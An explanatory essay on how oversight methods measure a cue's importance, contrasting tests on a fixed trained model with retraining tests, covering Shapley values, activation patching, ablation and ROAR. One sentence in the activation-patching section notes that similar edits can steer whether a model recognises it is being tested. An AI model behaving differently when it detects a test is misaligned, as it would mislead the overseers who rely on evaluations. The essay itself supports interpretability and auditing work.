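# Explaining the model versus explaining the data in AI oversight

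## The trained model and the data it learned from

Machine learning builds a program by fitting it to examples. People who oversee such programs often want to know whether a particular piece of information matters, such as whether a lending model depends on the applicant's postcode or whether a chatbot got an ability from one batch of documents. Two common ways to find out are to change the information given to the finished program and watch the output, or to remove the information from the examples and fit a new program. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions even when both are carried out correctly.

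For example, a boiler's controller might receive readings from two pressure gauges on the same vessel, which always show the same pressure, but use only gauge 1 to set a relief valve. The engineers fitted the controller to a log of past readings and correct valve settings, and the fit happened to settle on gauge 1 without anyone choosing it. If someone disconnects gauge 1, the controller receives a zero, keeps the valve shut and fails, even though gauge 2 still shows the right pressure. If the engineers instead remove gauge 1 from the log and refit the controller, the new controller uses gauge 2 and works as well as the old one did.

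The engineer who pulled the cable from gauge 1 will say that the boiler depends on the gauge, and the engineer who rebuilt the controller will say that the plant can manage without it. Both are right, because pulling the cable tests the installed controller, while rebuilding tests what the fitting process can learn from the log. Confusing the two findings is dangerous because someone who hears that a controller runs fine without gauge 1 might unplug the gauge on a boiler that still has the old controller.

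### Data, training procedure and model

D is the data, which here is the log. Each row covers one moment and holds two gauge readings and the correct valve setting. A is the training procedure, which is everything that turns D into a working program, including the kind of program allowed, the measure of error to reduce, the settings, the stopping rule and the random numbers used. The trained model is f = A(D).

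In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) use "algorithm" for A, meaning any procedure that takes in a data set and returns a model. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) distinguishes the "learning algorithm" (A) from the "trained algorithm" (f). Other authors use "algorithm" alone for either one.

Once training ends, changes to D do not affect f. The weights of f, the numbers that training adjusted, stay the same until someone trains f further or edits it. Deleting a page of the log does not change the controller on the wall. Likewise, a company that deletes a document from its archive does not change any language model already trained on it. The deployed model is the particular model in use or about to go into use.

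The same kind of model and training data can yield many different models that do equally well on new examples of the same sort. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the choice among them as arbitrary when the training procedure responds only to that performance. Because A uses random numbers, a second run on the boiler log might produce a controller that reads gauge 2, or one that averages the gauges. Nobody could tell these controllers apart on ordinary days. A fact about f may therefore not hold for the next model A produces.

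A cue is any piece of information in the input or training data that a model might use. Examples include a gauge reading, a word in an essay, a patch of an image, a column in a loan file and a whole set of documents. Gauge 2 is a cue even though the controller ignores it, because the controller could have used it. Some cues, like the gauges, appear both in the training data and in the input during use, so an engineer can remove them at either point. An engineer cannot remove a set of training documents once the model is running, because all that remains of them is whatever effect they had on the weights.

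Loss is average error. For the controller, it could be the gap between the valve setting it produces and the correct one, squared and averaged over many moments. For a program that sorts pictures, it could be the share it gets wrong. Loss on new cases is usually what matters, because a model can do well on D by memorising it. Most measures of a cue's importance are based on how much the loss rises when the cue is removed. They differ in what they mean by "removed" and in which model's loss they use.

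### Three objects that "importance" can describe

The fixed model f depends only on gauge 1, so gauge 2 is irrelevant to it. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives the strictest version of this idea, called functional relevance. An input is irrelevant to f if changing it, with every other input held fixed, never changes the output. The definition does not depend on how often any combination of inputs occurs. In one of the paper's examples, which is close to the boiler case, two inputs are always identical and a function averages them. The function depends on both inputs, even though either one alone carries all the information. A controller that averaged the two gauges would likewise depend on both, and losing either cable would disrupt it.

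The training procedure A is a different object. To find out whether it needs gauge 1, an analyst has to run it on a log without gauge 1 and see how good the resulting model is. Fisher and colleagues call this quantity algorithm reliance, and point out that because it compares two models, the old and the new, it does not measure how much either relies on the cue. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, make the same distinction between what a new model could learn and what a deployed model uses. In the boiler's case, the procedure can do without either gauge as long as it has the other, which an analyst who tests cues one at a time will miss. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, note that two perfectly correlated inputs both look unimportant when an analyst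 drops each in turn and retrains, however much predictive value they share.

The data can also be considered apart from any model or procedure that people actually have. "Data" here means slightly more than D, the log, which is a finite sample. It also includes the real process of fuel, steam and metal that produced the log and could have produced others. Someone who knew that process completely could choose, out of all possible functions, the one with the lowest loss, which is the best possible predictor. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) explains that the form of this predictor depends on the loss. If the loss is squared error, it gives the average outcome for each set of inputs; if the loss is the share of wrong labels, it gives the most probable label. Nobody ever has this predictor, but once the loss is chosen, the process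 alone determines how well it can do. Covert and colleagues use the term universal predictive power for how much it could gain from a given set of cues. The two gauges together have a great deal of this power, but gauge 1 adds none to gauge 2.

The training procedure and the best possible predictor lead to the same conclusion for the boiler, but to different conclusions in a small example from Raskutti and colleagues. In that example, one input is the square of another, and the outcome to predict equals that square. A procedure that can fit only straight lines predicts perfectly with both inputs but badly without the squared one. The best possible predictor would lose nothing, because the plain input contains the same information and it could square that input itself. So when a retrained model does worse without a cue, the remaining data may still contain the cue's information in a form that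 the training procedure cannot use. With large neural networks, the obstacle is more likely to be too few examples or too short a training run than a restriction to straight lines, but worse performance still doesn't show that the information is gone.

The data can also contain informative features that f does not use. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, observe that standard learning theory does not guarantee that a trained model uses every relevant feature, and that redundancy can leave informative features completely unused. Gauge 2 is such a feature. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, designed their measure to address the problem that a highly predictive feature can look unimportant only because the program under study makes little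 use of it. They define importance as a property of the process that generates the data, and treat models only as tools for estimating it.

Much of the literature divides importance into two kinds, but the boiler example needs three. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, call importance "intrinsic" when it belongs to the population behind the data and "extrinsic" when it belongs to a fitted prediction rule. Their extrinsic group includes both methods that scramble an input to a finished model and methods that leave the input out and fit again, so it would cover both pulling the cable and rebuilding the controller. The division suits their purpose of showing when a leave-it-out comparison approaches the intrinsic value. Roughly, it does so when the models fitted with and without the cue both get close enough to the best possible ones, and quickly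 enough as the data grows. That result connects the training procedure to the data, but it does not imply that the deployed model would work without the cue. The controller on gauge 1 is already as accurate as any controller could be, and it still fails when the cable is pulled.

### Who needs to know about which

The phrase "true to the model or true to the data" comes from the title of a 2020 paper by Chen, Janizek and colleagues. The paper contrasts a refused loan applicant, who needs to understand the bank's particular model, with a cancer biologist, who cares about the disease and hardly at all about the model.

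Someone studying the world through the data is in the biologist's position. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) argues that in many scenarios analysts want to draw conclusions about the process that produced the data more than they want to explain a model's internal mechanisms. For them, gauge 2 indicates pressure as well as gauge 1 does, and a report that gave it zero importance would mislead. They should still be careful about cause, because both gauges predict the pressure perfectly but moving a needle by hand would not change the pressure. Freiesleben and colleagues make this point more generally, noting that such inferences reveal only associations unless further assumptions are made.

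Someone planning the next training run needs to know about A. A plant manager who wants to save money by leaving gauge 1 out of the next installation can rely on the rebuilt controller. An AI developer faces the same sort of decision when considering whether to leave a set of documents out of the next model's training data. Neither can go by the best possible predictor, because they have to work with the training procedure they have. If that procedure can fit only straight lines, they need the squared input, even if a better method could do without it. Regulators sometimes need to examine training as well. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* suggests that the exact way a program learns from its errors may not matter to them, but that the goal of training is of key importance, and that the origin and quality of the training data may also need explaining.

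Someone deciding whether to release this model needs to know about f. Even if a different model, trained without some cue, would have done just as well, that model is not the one being released. The same holds for a person affected by a decision. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, imagine a risk model that reads only one of two associated inputs. In their court example, the model reads a convict's record of reoffending but not the convict's race. They argue that the convict should get an explanation that attributes the whole score to the record, since race does not enter the model. In a hospital, where the model reads a patient's high heart rate but not their obesity, they would give obesity part of the credit, because losing weight could lower the heart rate and with it the predicted risk of a heart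 attack.

They also dispute the labels that Chen and colleagues attached. An explanation that shares credit with an associated input still describes this model's output, so in their view it is true to both the model and the data. That seems right, but the advice to the patient depends on the belief that weight affects heart rate, which the association between the two columns does not establish by itself. The explanation given to the convict also does not settle whether the model is fair, since a record associated with race can carry some of the same information.

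Freiesleben and colleagues call the examination of f "model audit" and the study of the world through it "scientific inference", and say the two "must not be conflated". An auditor is sceptical of the model and checks it against known facts or legal and ethical standards, while a scientist trusts it and hopes to learn something new from it. One person may do both jobs, but the audit has to come first, because a model that cannot yet be trusted is a poor tool for studying anything else. Auditors also have reason to examine behaviour that a scientist can ignore, such as the model's output for combinations of inputs that never occur in reality. For example, the log has no moment when gauge 1 shows zero while gauge 2 is near the red line, but a cut cable would give the controller those readings.

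## Changing the input or the internals of a trained model

An intervention test changes a cue, or a component inside the model, while leaving the weights alone. Pulling the cable from gauge 1 is a rough version. In a more careful version, a tester runs the model on cases with known correct answers and records the loss, then replaces the cue with something else in every case, runs the same model again and compares the two losses. If nobody knows the correct answers, the tester can compare the outputs instead. Changing the input requires only the ability to run the model, so an outsider can test a system whose workings are secret.

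### Model reliance

Fisher and colleagues turned this test into a number, model reliance. Take two cases, a and b, drawn independently. Keep the correct answer and all the other cues from b, but take the cue under test from a. The model's average loss on such mixed cases is e_switch, its average loss on ordinary cases is e_orig, and model reliance is the first divided by the second:

MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f)

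A value of 1 means that scrambling the cue doesn't change the loss, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the loss. The value can be below 1, for instance when a model treats a cue as a sign of high pressure although it is a sign of low pressure. Such a model does better with the cue scrambled, and there is usually a better model that ignores the cue.

Suppose the boiler's log covers three moments, with correct valve settings of 2, 4 and 6, and both gauges match those settings. The controller copies gauge 1 but always opens the valve 1 too far, so its squared error is always 1 and e_orig is 1. Pairing each reading of gauge 1 with the correct settings from the other two moments gives six mixed cases, with squared errors of 1, 9, 9, 1, 25 and 9. Their average is 9, and dividing it by e_orig gives a reliance on gauge 1 of 9. Scrambling gauge 2 doesn't change any output, so the controller's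 reliance on gauge 2 is 1.

Going through every possible pairing takes too long with a large data set, so Fisher and colleagues also give a quicker estimate that splits the data in half and swaps the cue's values between the halves. An older measure, which Leo Breiman devised for random forests (models that average many decision trees), shuffles the cue's column once. If a model made no errors, the ratio of the two losses would require dividing by zero, but the difference between them would still work.

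### What to put in the cue's place

Scrambling is only one way to remove a cue. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods partly by how they remove cues. Some methods replace a cue with zero or another default value, and others replace it with values drawn from the data. Still others train a separate model for each set of cues, which makes them retraining tests.

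The simplest replacement is a constant, but the result depends on which constant the tester picks. A pressure reading of zero normally means the boiler is cold, so the controller keeps the valve shut. Replacing the reading with the average pressure would do little harm on an average day. Zero is the right choice for testing the effect of a cut cable, but neither constant is better for measuring how much the controller uses gauge 1 in general.

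Model reliance replaces a feature's value with one drawn from the whole population, which is plausible by itself but may not fit the rest of the case. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. These inputs are off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in training, and the model's behaviour on them may reveal little about how it normally works.

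Hooker and Mentch measured the effect with simulated data. They made the outcome a weighted sum of ten cues plus a little noise, so they knew the right order of importance, and they gave the first five cues equal weight. When all ten cues were independent, shuffling produced the right order for random forests, neural networks and linear models. When the first two cues had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling still produced the right order for the linear models. For the forests and neural networks, it ranked those two cues above the other three of equal weight, and often above a cue with a weight 20% larger.

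A random forest predicts by averaging nearby training examples. When a combination of inputs is far from all of them, the examples it averages may come from either end of the data. In a simpler simulation, only one of two correlated cues affected the outcome, and the forest learned this correctly where it had data. Away from the data, its predictions also varied with the irrelevant cue, and shuffling moved many test cases into those regions. A linear model applies the same formula everywhere, so its predictions there are sensible if the formula is right.

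Hooker and Mentch call such results misleading, and they are for someone studying the world. But they accurately describe the random forest, which matters to an auditor if such inputs can occur in use. A broken gauge cable can produce one, but a pensions model will hardly ever receive a record of a retired six-year-old.

A tester can avoid impossible cases by drawing a replacement that is consistent with the other cues. In a conditional version of model reliance, the tester predicts the cue from the other cues, shuffles only the part that the prediction misses, and adds it back to the prediction. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that this can still produce points outside the range of the data, as it did with two cues that had a correlation of 0.95. To fix this, they convert each cue's values to positions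 on a bell curve, do the shuffling there, and convert back. If the converted cues jointly follow a normal distribution, the new points follow the same distribution as the old ones.

A conditional measure, however, answers a different question, because it captures only the information in a cue that the other cues lack. Gauge 2's reading determines gauge 1's, so the only consistent replacement for a reading of gauge 1 is the original reading. Conditional reliance on gauge 1 is therefore 1, although the controller reads nothing else. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) describes the same trade-off: replacement from the whole population can create unrealistic combinations, while conditional replacement "changes the question being answered".

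Another option is to edit the whole case so that it stays realistic. For the boiler, that means raising the pressure itself, so that both gauges move. For language models, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) replaced a detail in true statements with a false one of the same type, leaving all the other words alone. Tests that edit the premise of a reasoning problem work similarly. The difficulty is deciding what else should change along with the cue. Raising the pressure shows that the controller responds to pressure, but not which gauge it reads.

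Remove-and-retrain benchmarks train a new model on the altered data so that these inputs are no longer unusual for the model, but the loss they measure is the new model's rather than the original's.

### Shapley values from a fixed model

Model reliance covers a whole data set, but people often want to know about a single output, such as how much each cue contributed to one applicant's score. Many methods use Shapley values for this, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The cues are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The expected output is the average output when no cues are known. The analyst then reveals the cues one at a time and credits each with the change it makes to the expected output. A cue's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders, and the values of all the cues add up to the difference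 between this output and the average.

To apply the rule, the analyst needs an expected output when only some of the cues are known. The interventional version draws the unknown cues from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. The observational (or conditional) version draws values consistent with the known ones. As before, the choice is whether to break or keep the links among the cues.

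Suppose a controller outputs gauge 1's reading, the average pressure is 5, and both gauges now show 8. In the interventional version, revealing gauge 1 raises the expected output from 5 to 8 and revealing gauge 2 doesn't change it, so gauge 1 gets a credit of 3 and gauge 2 gets 0. In the observational version, whichever gauge is revealed first raises the expected output to 8, because its reading determines the other's. Each gauge comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a credit of 1.5, even though the controller never reads gauge 2.

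For a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its cues, the interventional value has a short formula:

φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)

Here βᵢ is the cue's coefficient, xᵢ its value in this case and μᵢ its mean. Gauge 1 has a coefficient of 1, which gives 1 × (8 − 5) = 3. A cue with a coefficient of 0 always gets 0. The observational value also depends on how the cues vary together, which the analyst has to estimate from data. If the two gauges became unrelated, gauge 2's observational value would fall from 1.5 to 0 without any change to the controller. So an analyst can run a method on a fixed model and still be describing the data.

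Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with US health survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input. Interventional values gave it no credit, but observational values gave it some once the researchers added it to the list of cues to explain, and the other cues became relatively less important. Body mass index is correlated with cues that the model uses, so the observational method assigned it some of their credit.

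Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same thing in a linear model of diabetes progression in 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten cues, yet observational Shapley values also credited the other seven. They warn that someone checking for fairness could wrongly conclude that a model is sensitive to a cue it ignores. Chen and colleagues see a use for this behaviour, since credit to an excluded cue such as sex or race may reveal that the model depends on it indirectly. Both points hold, provided the reader knows which version of the Shapley value was used.

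Estimating the observational version is also hard. The obvious method averages the model's outputs over training examples that share the known values. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if each of a case's values occurs only once in the data, this method gives every cue equal credit, whatever the model does. Analysts can avoid this by counting nearby values as matches, but the credits then depend on how close two values must be to match.

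*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) goes further and estimates Shapley-style values without running the model, using only a table of inputs and the model's outputs for them. Two models can give identical outputs and still have different Shapley values, so Fonseca and Stoyanovich describe their estimates as true to the data and do not claim to recover the values of any particular model. These estimates may be the best an outsider can get for a closed system, but a low score for race would not show that the system ignores race.

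Researchers disagree about which version is right in general. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue from the theory of causation for the interventional version, which replaces a dropped cue with draws from the whole population. Covert and colleagues argue that only conditional replacement is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both, because the conditional version requires a further model of how the cues are related and the interventional version creates off-distribution inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) urges researchers to state which version they compute.

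Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they support this with two experiments. For the loan applicant's case, they trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict default. They ranked each applicant's cues by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, one after another, to the average applicant's value. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

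This result is nearly true by definition. The model was linear in the log odds of default, the scale used to measure risk, so setting a cue to its mean changes the log odds by the coefficient times the distance from the mean, which is the interventional value. The experiment does illustrate how the observational ranking can lead an applicant to change something the model never uses. It does not establish that an applicant could change the cues in real life, or that changing one would leave the others unchanged.

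For the biologist's case, they used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response. The response was the sum of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep a few cues from each correlated group and set the other coefficients to zero. Both kinds of Shapley value found the causal genes better than chance, but the observational ranking recovered more of them at every point in the list. Observational values could still credit a causal gene that the Lasso had dropped in favour of a correlated neighbour.

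They then replaced the Lasso with Elastic Net, which tends to spread weight across correlated cues, and went back to interventional values. These recovered more of the causal genes than with the Lasso. The explanation method still described only the model, but the new model used more of the relevant genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the observational values had taken six hours. The two approaches worked about equally well, but only someone who is free to change the model, as the biologist is, can use the Elastic Net approach.

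### Changing activations inside a network

A tester with access to a model's weights can also change its internals. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each unit produces a number, its activation, which later layers use. In ablation, the tester switches off a component by setting its activation to zero or some neutral value. In activation patching, the tester replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different input. For example, a language model should continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he". If copying an activation from the same sentence about a queen changes the answer to "she", that activation can determine the pronoun. Similar edits let researchers steer whether a model recognises that it is being tested.

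The tester again has to choose a replacement. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists several in use, including zeros, averages, activations resampled from other inputs and optimised values. It notes that results depend on this choice, the measure of output and the reference data, and that researchers often don't state these choices.

Internal changes can be off-distribution too. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose a network's normal activations for some class fill a circle of radius r. A tester who combines the horizontal position of one point on the edge with the vertical position of another can produce an activation r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. They also found that three popular methods all produced activations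 outside the normal range of variation in real networks.

Some differences from normal activations are harmless because later layers ignore them. A change is dangerous when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that normal inputs never activate. Grant and colleagues built a tiny network that sorts inputs into A and B, and added the average difference between the two classes to the activations of B inputs. The network then answered A. But for one of the two B inputs, the answer came entirely from a unit that is inactive for every real A input. A tester would see the expected answer and take it as evidence for a mechanism that the network never normally uses.

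Finding out how often this happens in practice is harder, because nobody knows the true mechanism of a large model. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models and ran about 1.4 million interventions. The pathways were inactive on all the test sentences, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which successful interventions depended on them. Two common measures of how far an altered activation lies from normal ones did no better than guessing at identifying these interventions in the pronoun task, and little better on any task. In the pronoun task, the interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to normal than the others did.

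Checking later units worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while holding later units within the ranges they show in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of their normal ranges. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

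In unmodified versions of the older GPT-2 and Pythia language models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model from Alibaba, the figure was about 30% for one task, in a search that Liu and Chen had deliberately prevented from using the genuine signal. Ordinary patching results are therefore probably sound more often than not, but results from methods that search hard for a successful intervention deserve more suspicion.

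*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of how Google's Gemma 3 states its confidence, shows a useful safeguard. The researchers patched activations at one position in the text and also made the same changes at the next position, where the disturbance was about as large. Patching the first position restored 24.3% of the model's confidence, while patching the next restored none. The altered activations also stayed within the normal range of variation, but given what Liu and Chen found about distance, the comparison between positions is the stronger evidence.

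### When switching off a component changes little

Switching off a component may barely change a model's output even if the model was using it. For example, a boiler controller might normally set its valve using gauge 1 but have a built-in rule to use gauge 2 whenever gauge 1 shows zero. Disconnecting gauge 1 would not move the valve, because the controller would switch to gauge 2 without being refitted.

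Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, are responsible for much of the model's preference for that name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that switching off all three changes the model's margin in favour of the right name by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57, because eight backup heads make up most of the loss. Switching off both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of switching off each group separately.

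Ahmad and colleagues argue that many of the supposed backups counteract the main component all the time, rather than activating when it fails, as the usual account of such compensation holds. When a tester removes the main component, this counteracting effect disappears too, so the output falls by less than the component's real contribution.

They tested this on four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in those neurons by a dose λ, where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. They then measured the contribution E of other parts of the network to the correct verdict. If a part responds in proportion to the signal, its contribution follows a straight line:

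E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ is negative for a counterweight. A backup that switched on only in an emergency would give a flat line and then a rise. Of the 81 parts examined, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at doses in between reasonably well. In an ordinary ablation, the tester does not choose the dose, and it differs from one input to the next.

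The evidence comes mainly from one task and one word of output, and Ahmad and colleagues selected parts whose effect on words like "true" and "false" was easy to interpret. On the GPT-2 task with the names, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved as counterweights, which fits their account but doesn't rule out others. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports signs of both processes in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve earlier text, one at a time, the response of backup heads grew and the standing suppression from other heads almost disappeared. On either account, a small change after ablation is poor evidence that a component was doing nothing.

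Ablating a component can leave a model's answer unchanged even when nothing compensates for the loss. Suppose two components each contribute −½ to a decision score, for a total of −1, and the model answers "no" whenever the score is negative. Ablating one component, or switching it off, leaves the score at −½, so the answer is still "no". Patching that component instead, by replacing its −½ with a value of +1 from another input, raises the score to +½ and flips the answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised network, every component in a group can be enough to flip a decision when patched, while none flips it when ablated. A tester who used only ablation would conclude that each of these components is dispensable.

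Switching off components in combination would catch many of these cases, but there are too many combinations to try them all. Gong and colleagues instead measure each candidate's effect twice, once with the main components working and once with them switched off, and look for candidates whose effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.941 at picking out GPT-2's known backup heads, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to a useless component until the main components are switched off. The tester still has to know which components are the main ones. When they switched off other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score for finding the backups fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

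## Removing a cue and training again

In a retraining test, the tester deletes the cue from the training data, trains a new model and compares its loss with that of a model trained on all the data. The new model was trained on inputs without the cue, so the test avoids the off-distribution problem, but it measures a model that nobody has deployed.

### Running the test

The tester sets some cases aside, runs the training procedure A on the full data, and records the resulting model's loss on the cases set aside. The tester then deletes the cue from the training data and the test cases alike, runs A again from a fresh random start, and records the new loss. The result is the difference:

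AR = loss(model trained without the cue) − loss(model trained on everything)

AR stands for algorithm reliance. Fisher and colleagues chose the name because the two models share a training algorithm. When the cue is one column of a table, statisticians call the procedure leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such measures, also covers leaving out a group of cues at once. It includes the reverse test too, which trains a model on a single cue and compares it with a model that has no cues.

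Testers can simply delete a column from a table, but an image needs a value at every position, so they fill the deleted pixels with a constant in both the training and the test images. The new model then learns to treat the constant as uninformative. With a table, testers can instead shuffle the column's values in the training data, which breaks their link with the correct answers.

Everything else about A should stay the same, which is difficult. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, tuned each procedure's settings once on the full set of cues and reused them for every smaller set, because a new search each time would have taken too much computation. They point out that settings that suit the full data may not suit the reduced data. Poor settings can then account for some of the measured difference.

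Their study also includes a borderline case. A tabular foundation model is a network already trained on many tables, and it makes predictions for a new table by reading labelled rows from it, without changing its weights. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen removed the column from both the labelled rows and the cases to predict. This is still a retraining test, because the labelled rows are the training data and the network makes new predictions from the remaining columns.

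Random choices in training are a further source of error. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an experiment with 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds, the numbers that determine those choices. The researchers ranked the cues in each model by Shapley value on the same test cases. The order was unstable across models for 23% of the pairs of cues, and the highest reversal rate was 0.51, about what chance would give. When each seed also had its own split into training and test cases, the share of unstable pairs rose to 37%.

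These scores were for single models. A retraining test subtracts one model's score from another's, and both scores vary in this way. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) found that LOCO scores varied much more than scores from methods that keep one model. The researchers added an artificial cue that had a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the real cues and contributed nothing of its own. With unlimited data, LOCO would give this cue a score of zero. In practice its LOCO scores varied widely and were often not zero, while shuffling the cue in the fitted model gave zero, because that model had learned to ignore it. A tester should therefore train several models with the cue and several without, and take a difference seriously only if it is large compared with the variation among models trained on the same data.

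### Why algorithm reliance describes neither model

Fisher and colleagues point out that algorithm reliance is a function of two models and measures neither model's reliance. In the boiler example, the controller that copies gauge 1 and opens the valve 1 too far has a loss of 1 and a model reliance of 9 on that gauge. Suppose the engineers delete gauge 1 from the log and train again, and the new controller copies gauge 2 with the same fault. Its loss is also 1, so the algorithm reliance on gauge 1 is 0, although each controller depends heavily on the one gauge it reads.

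### Predictive power, with and without a model

Algorithm reliance still depends on how good A is, while universal predictive power does not. For a set of cues S, Covert and colleagues define it as

v(S) = min over ŷ of E[ℓ(ŷ, Y)] − min over g of E[ℓ(g(X_S), Y)]

Y is the correct answer, X_S stands for the values of the cues in S, ℓ is the loss on one case, and E is the average over the process that produces the data. The first term is the loss of the best constant guess ŷ. The second is the lowest loss that any function g can achieve using only the cues in S.

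In the boiler's three-moment log, the correct valve settings were 2, 4 and 6. The best constant guess is 4, with squared errors of 4, 0 and 4, so its loss is about 2.67. Either gauge alone allows perfect predictions, so v = 2.67 for gauge 1, for gauge 2 and for both together. Deleting either gauge from the pair therefore reduces v by 2.67 − 2.67 = 0, while deleting both reduces it by 2.67.

Two perfectly correlated cues each look unimportant when deleted alone because the other supplies the same information. Someone who read the two zeros together would conclude that the controller needs neither gauge. Training on one cue at a time avoids this mistake, but each gauge then scores 2.67, which counts the same information twice. Deleting cues in groups helps if the tester knows which ones belong together. Trying every combination would solve the problem, but ten cues have 1,024 combinations,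 and each needs its own training runs.

The effect sets in gradually as cues become more alike. Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, worked out both kinds of test for linear regression. Scrambling a cue with coefficient β in the fitted model raises the squared error by 2β² times the cue's variance, however closely the cue resembles the others. After retraining, the square root of the rise in squared error is roughly

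β(1 − Δ)

where Δ is a measure of overlap that runs from 0 for unrelated cues to 1 for identical ones. The derivation relies on a conjecture about how the remaining cues take over the lost coefficient, which Bladen and colleagues checked by simulation and did not prove. They found that the results were also a reasonable approximation for random forests.

An example from Yasenov and Adams-Cohen shows how far overlap can distort a ranking. The outcome is the product of two independent cues, Z and W, plus noise. A third cue, Q, is an imperfect copy of Z with correlation ρ. If every cue has variance 1, deleting W raises the best possible squared error by 1, while deleting Z raises it by only 1 − ρ², which is 0.19 when ρ is 0.9. Yet Z and W have the same role in the formula, and scrambling either one in a model that multiplies them raises the squared error by 2. Training on one cue at a time scores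 all three at zero, because none of them predicts the product without the other factor.

Covert and colleagues also define a model-based predictive power, for a fixed model f:

v_f(S) = E[ℓ(f_∅, Y)] − E[ℓ(f_S(X_S), Y)]

The restricted model f_S gives f's average output over all cases that share the known values of the cues in S, and f_∅ is f's average output when no cues are known. A controller that ignored both gauges and always set the valve to 4 would have v_f = 0 for every set of cues, although v would still be 2.67. v_f and v are equal in certain cases where f is the best possible predictor. With cross-entropy, a common loss for models that output probabilities, both then equal the mutual information between the cues and the answer, which is how much knowing the cues reduces uncertainty about the answer.

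Model-based power depends on the data, as observational Shapley values do, so gauge 2 still gets the full 2.67 when a controller copies gauge 1 exactly.

### Grading explanations by retraining

The best-documented dispute about retraining concerns its use to test explanations. Many methods explain an image classifier's decision by giving every pixel a score. Nobody knows the true scores, so researchers have to judge the methods indirectly. One test that takes little compute is to blank out the highest-scoring pixels and see how quickly the classifier fails. But the classifier might fail only because it wasn't trained on images with missing pixels.

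Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed retraining as the remedy in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each image in the training and test sets, they ranked the pixels by the explanation method's scores and replaced a chosen share of them, highest first, with the average colour. They then trained five new networks from scratch on the altered images and averaged their accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better explanation method, since the method has presumably found the pixels that matter. They compared each method with random scores and with a simple edge detector, neither of which uses the trained network.

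The random scores gave the most striking results. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly classified 76.68% of test images from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. When a random 90% of the pixels were blanked out, the same network scored 0.5%. New networks trained on images with 90% of the pixels missing scored 63.53%, so a random tenth of the pixels retains most of the information needed to name the object. The original network's drop in accuracy therefore accurately measures how that network behaves on such images, but it cannot measure how much information was lost.

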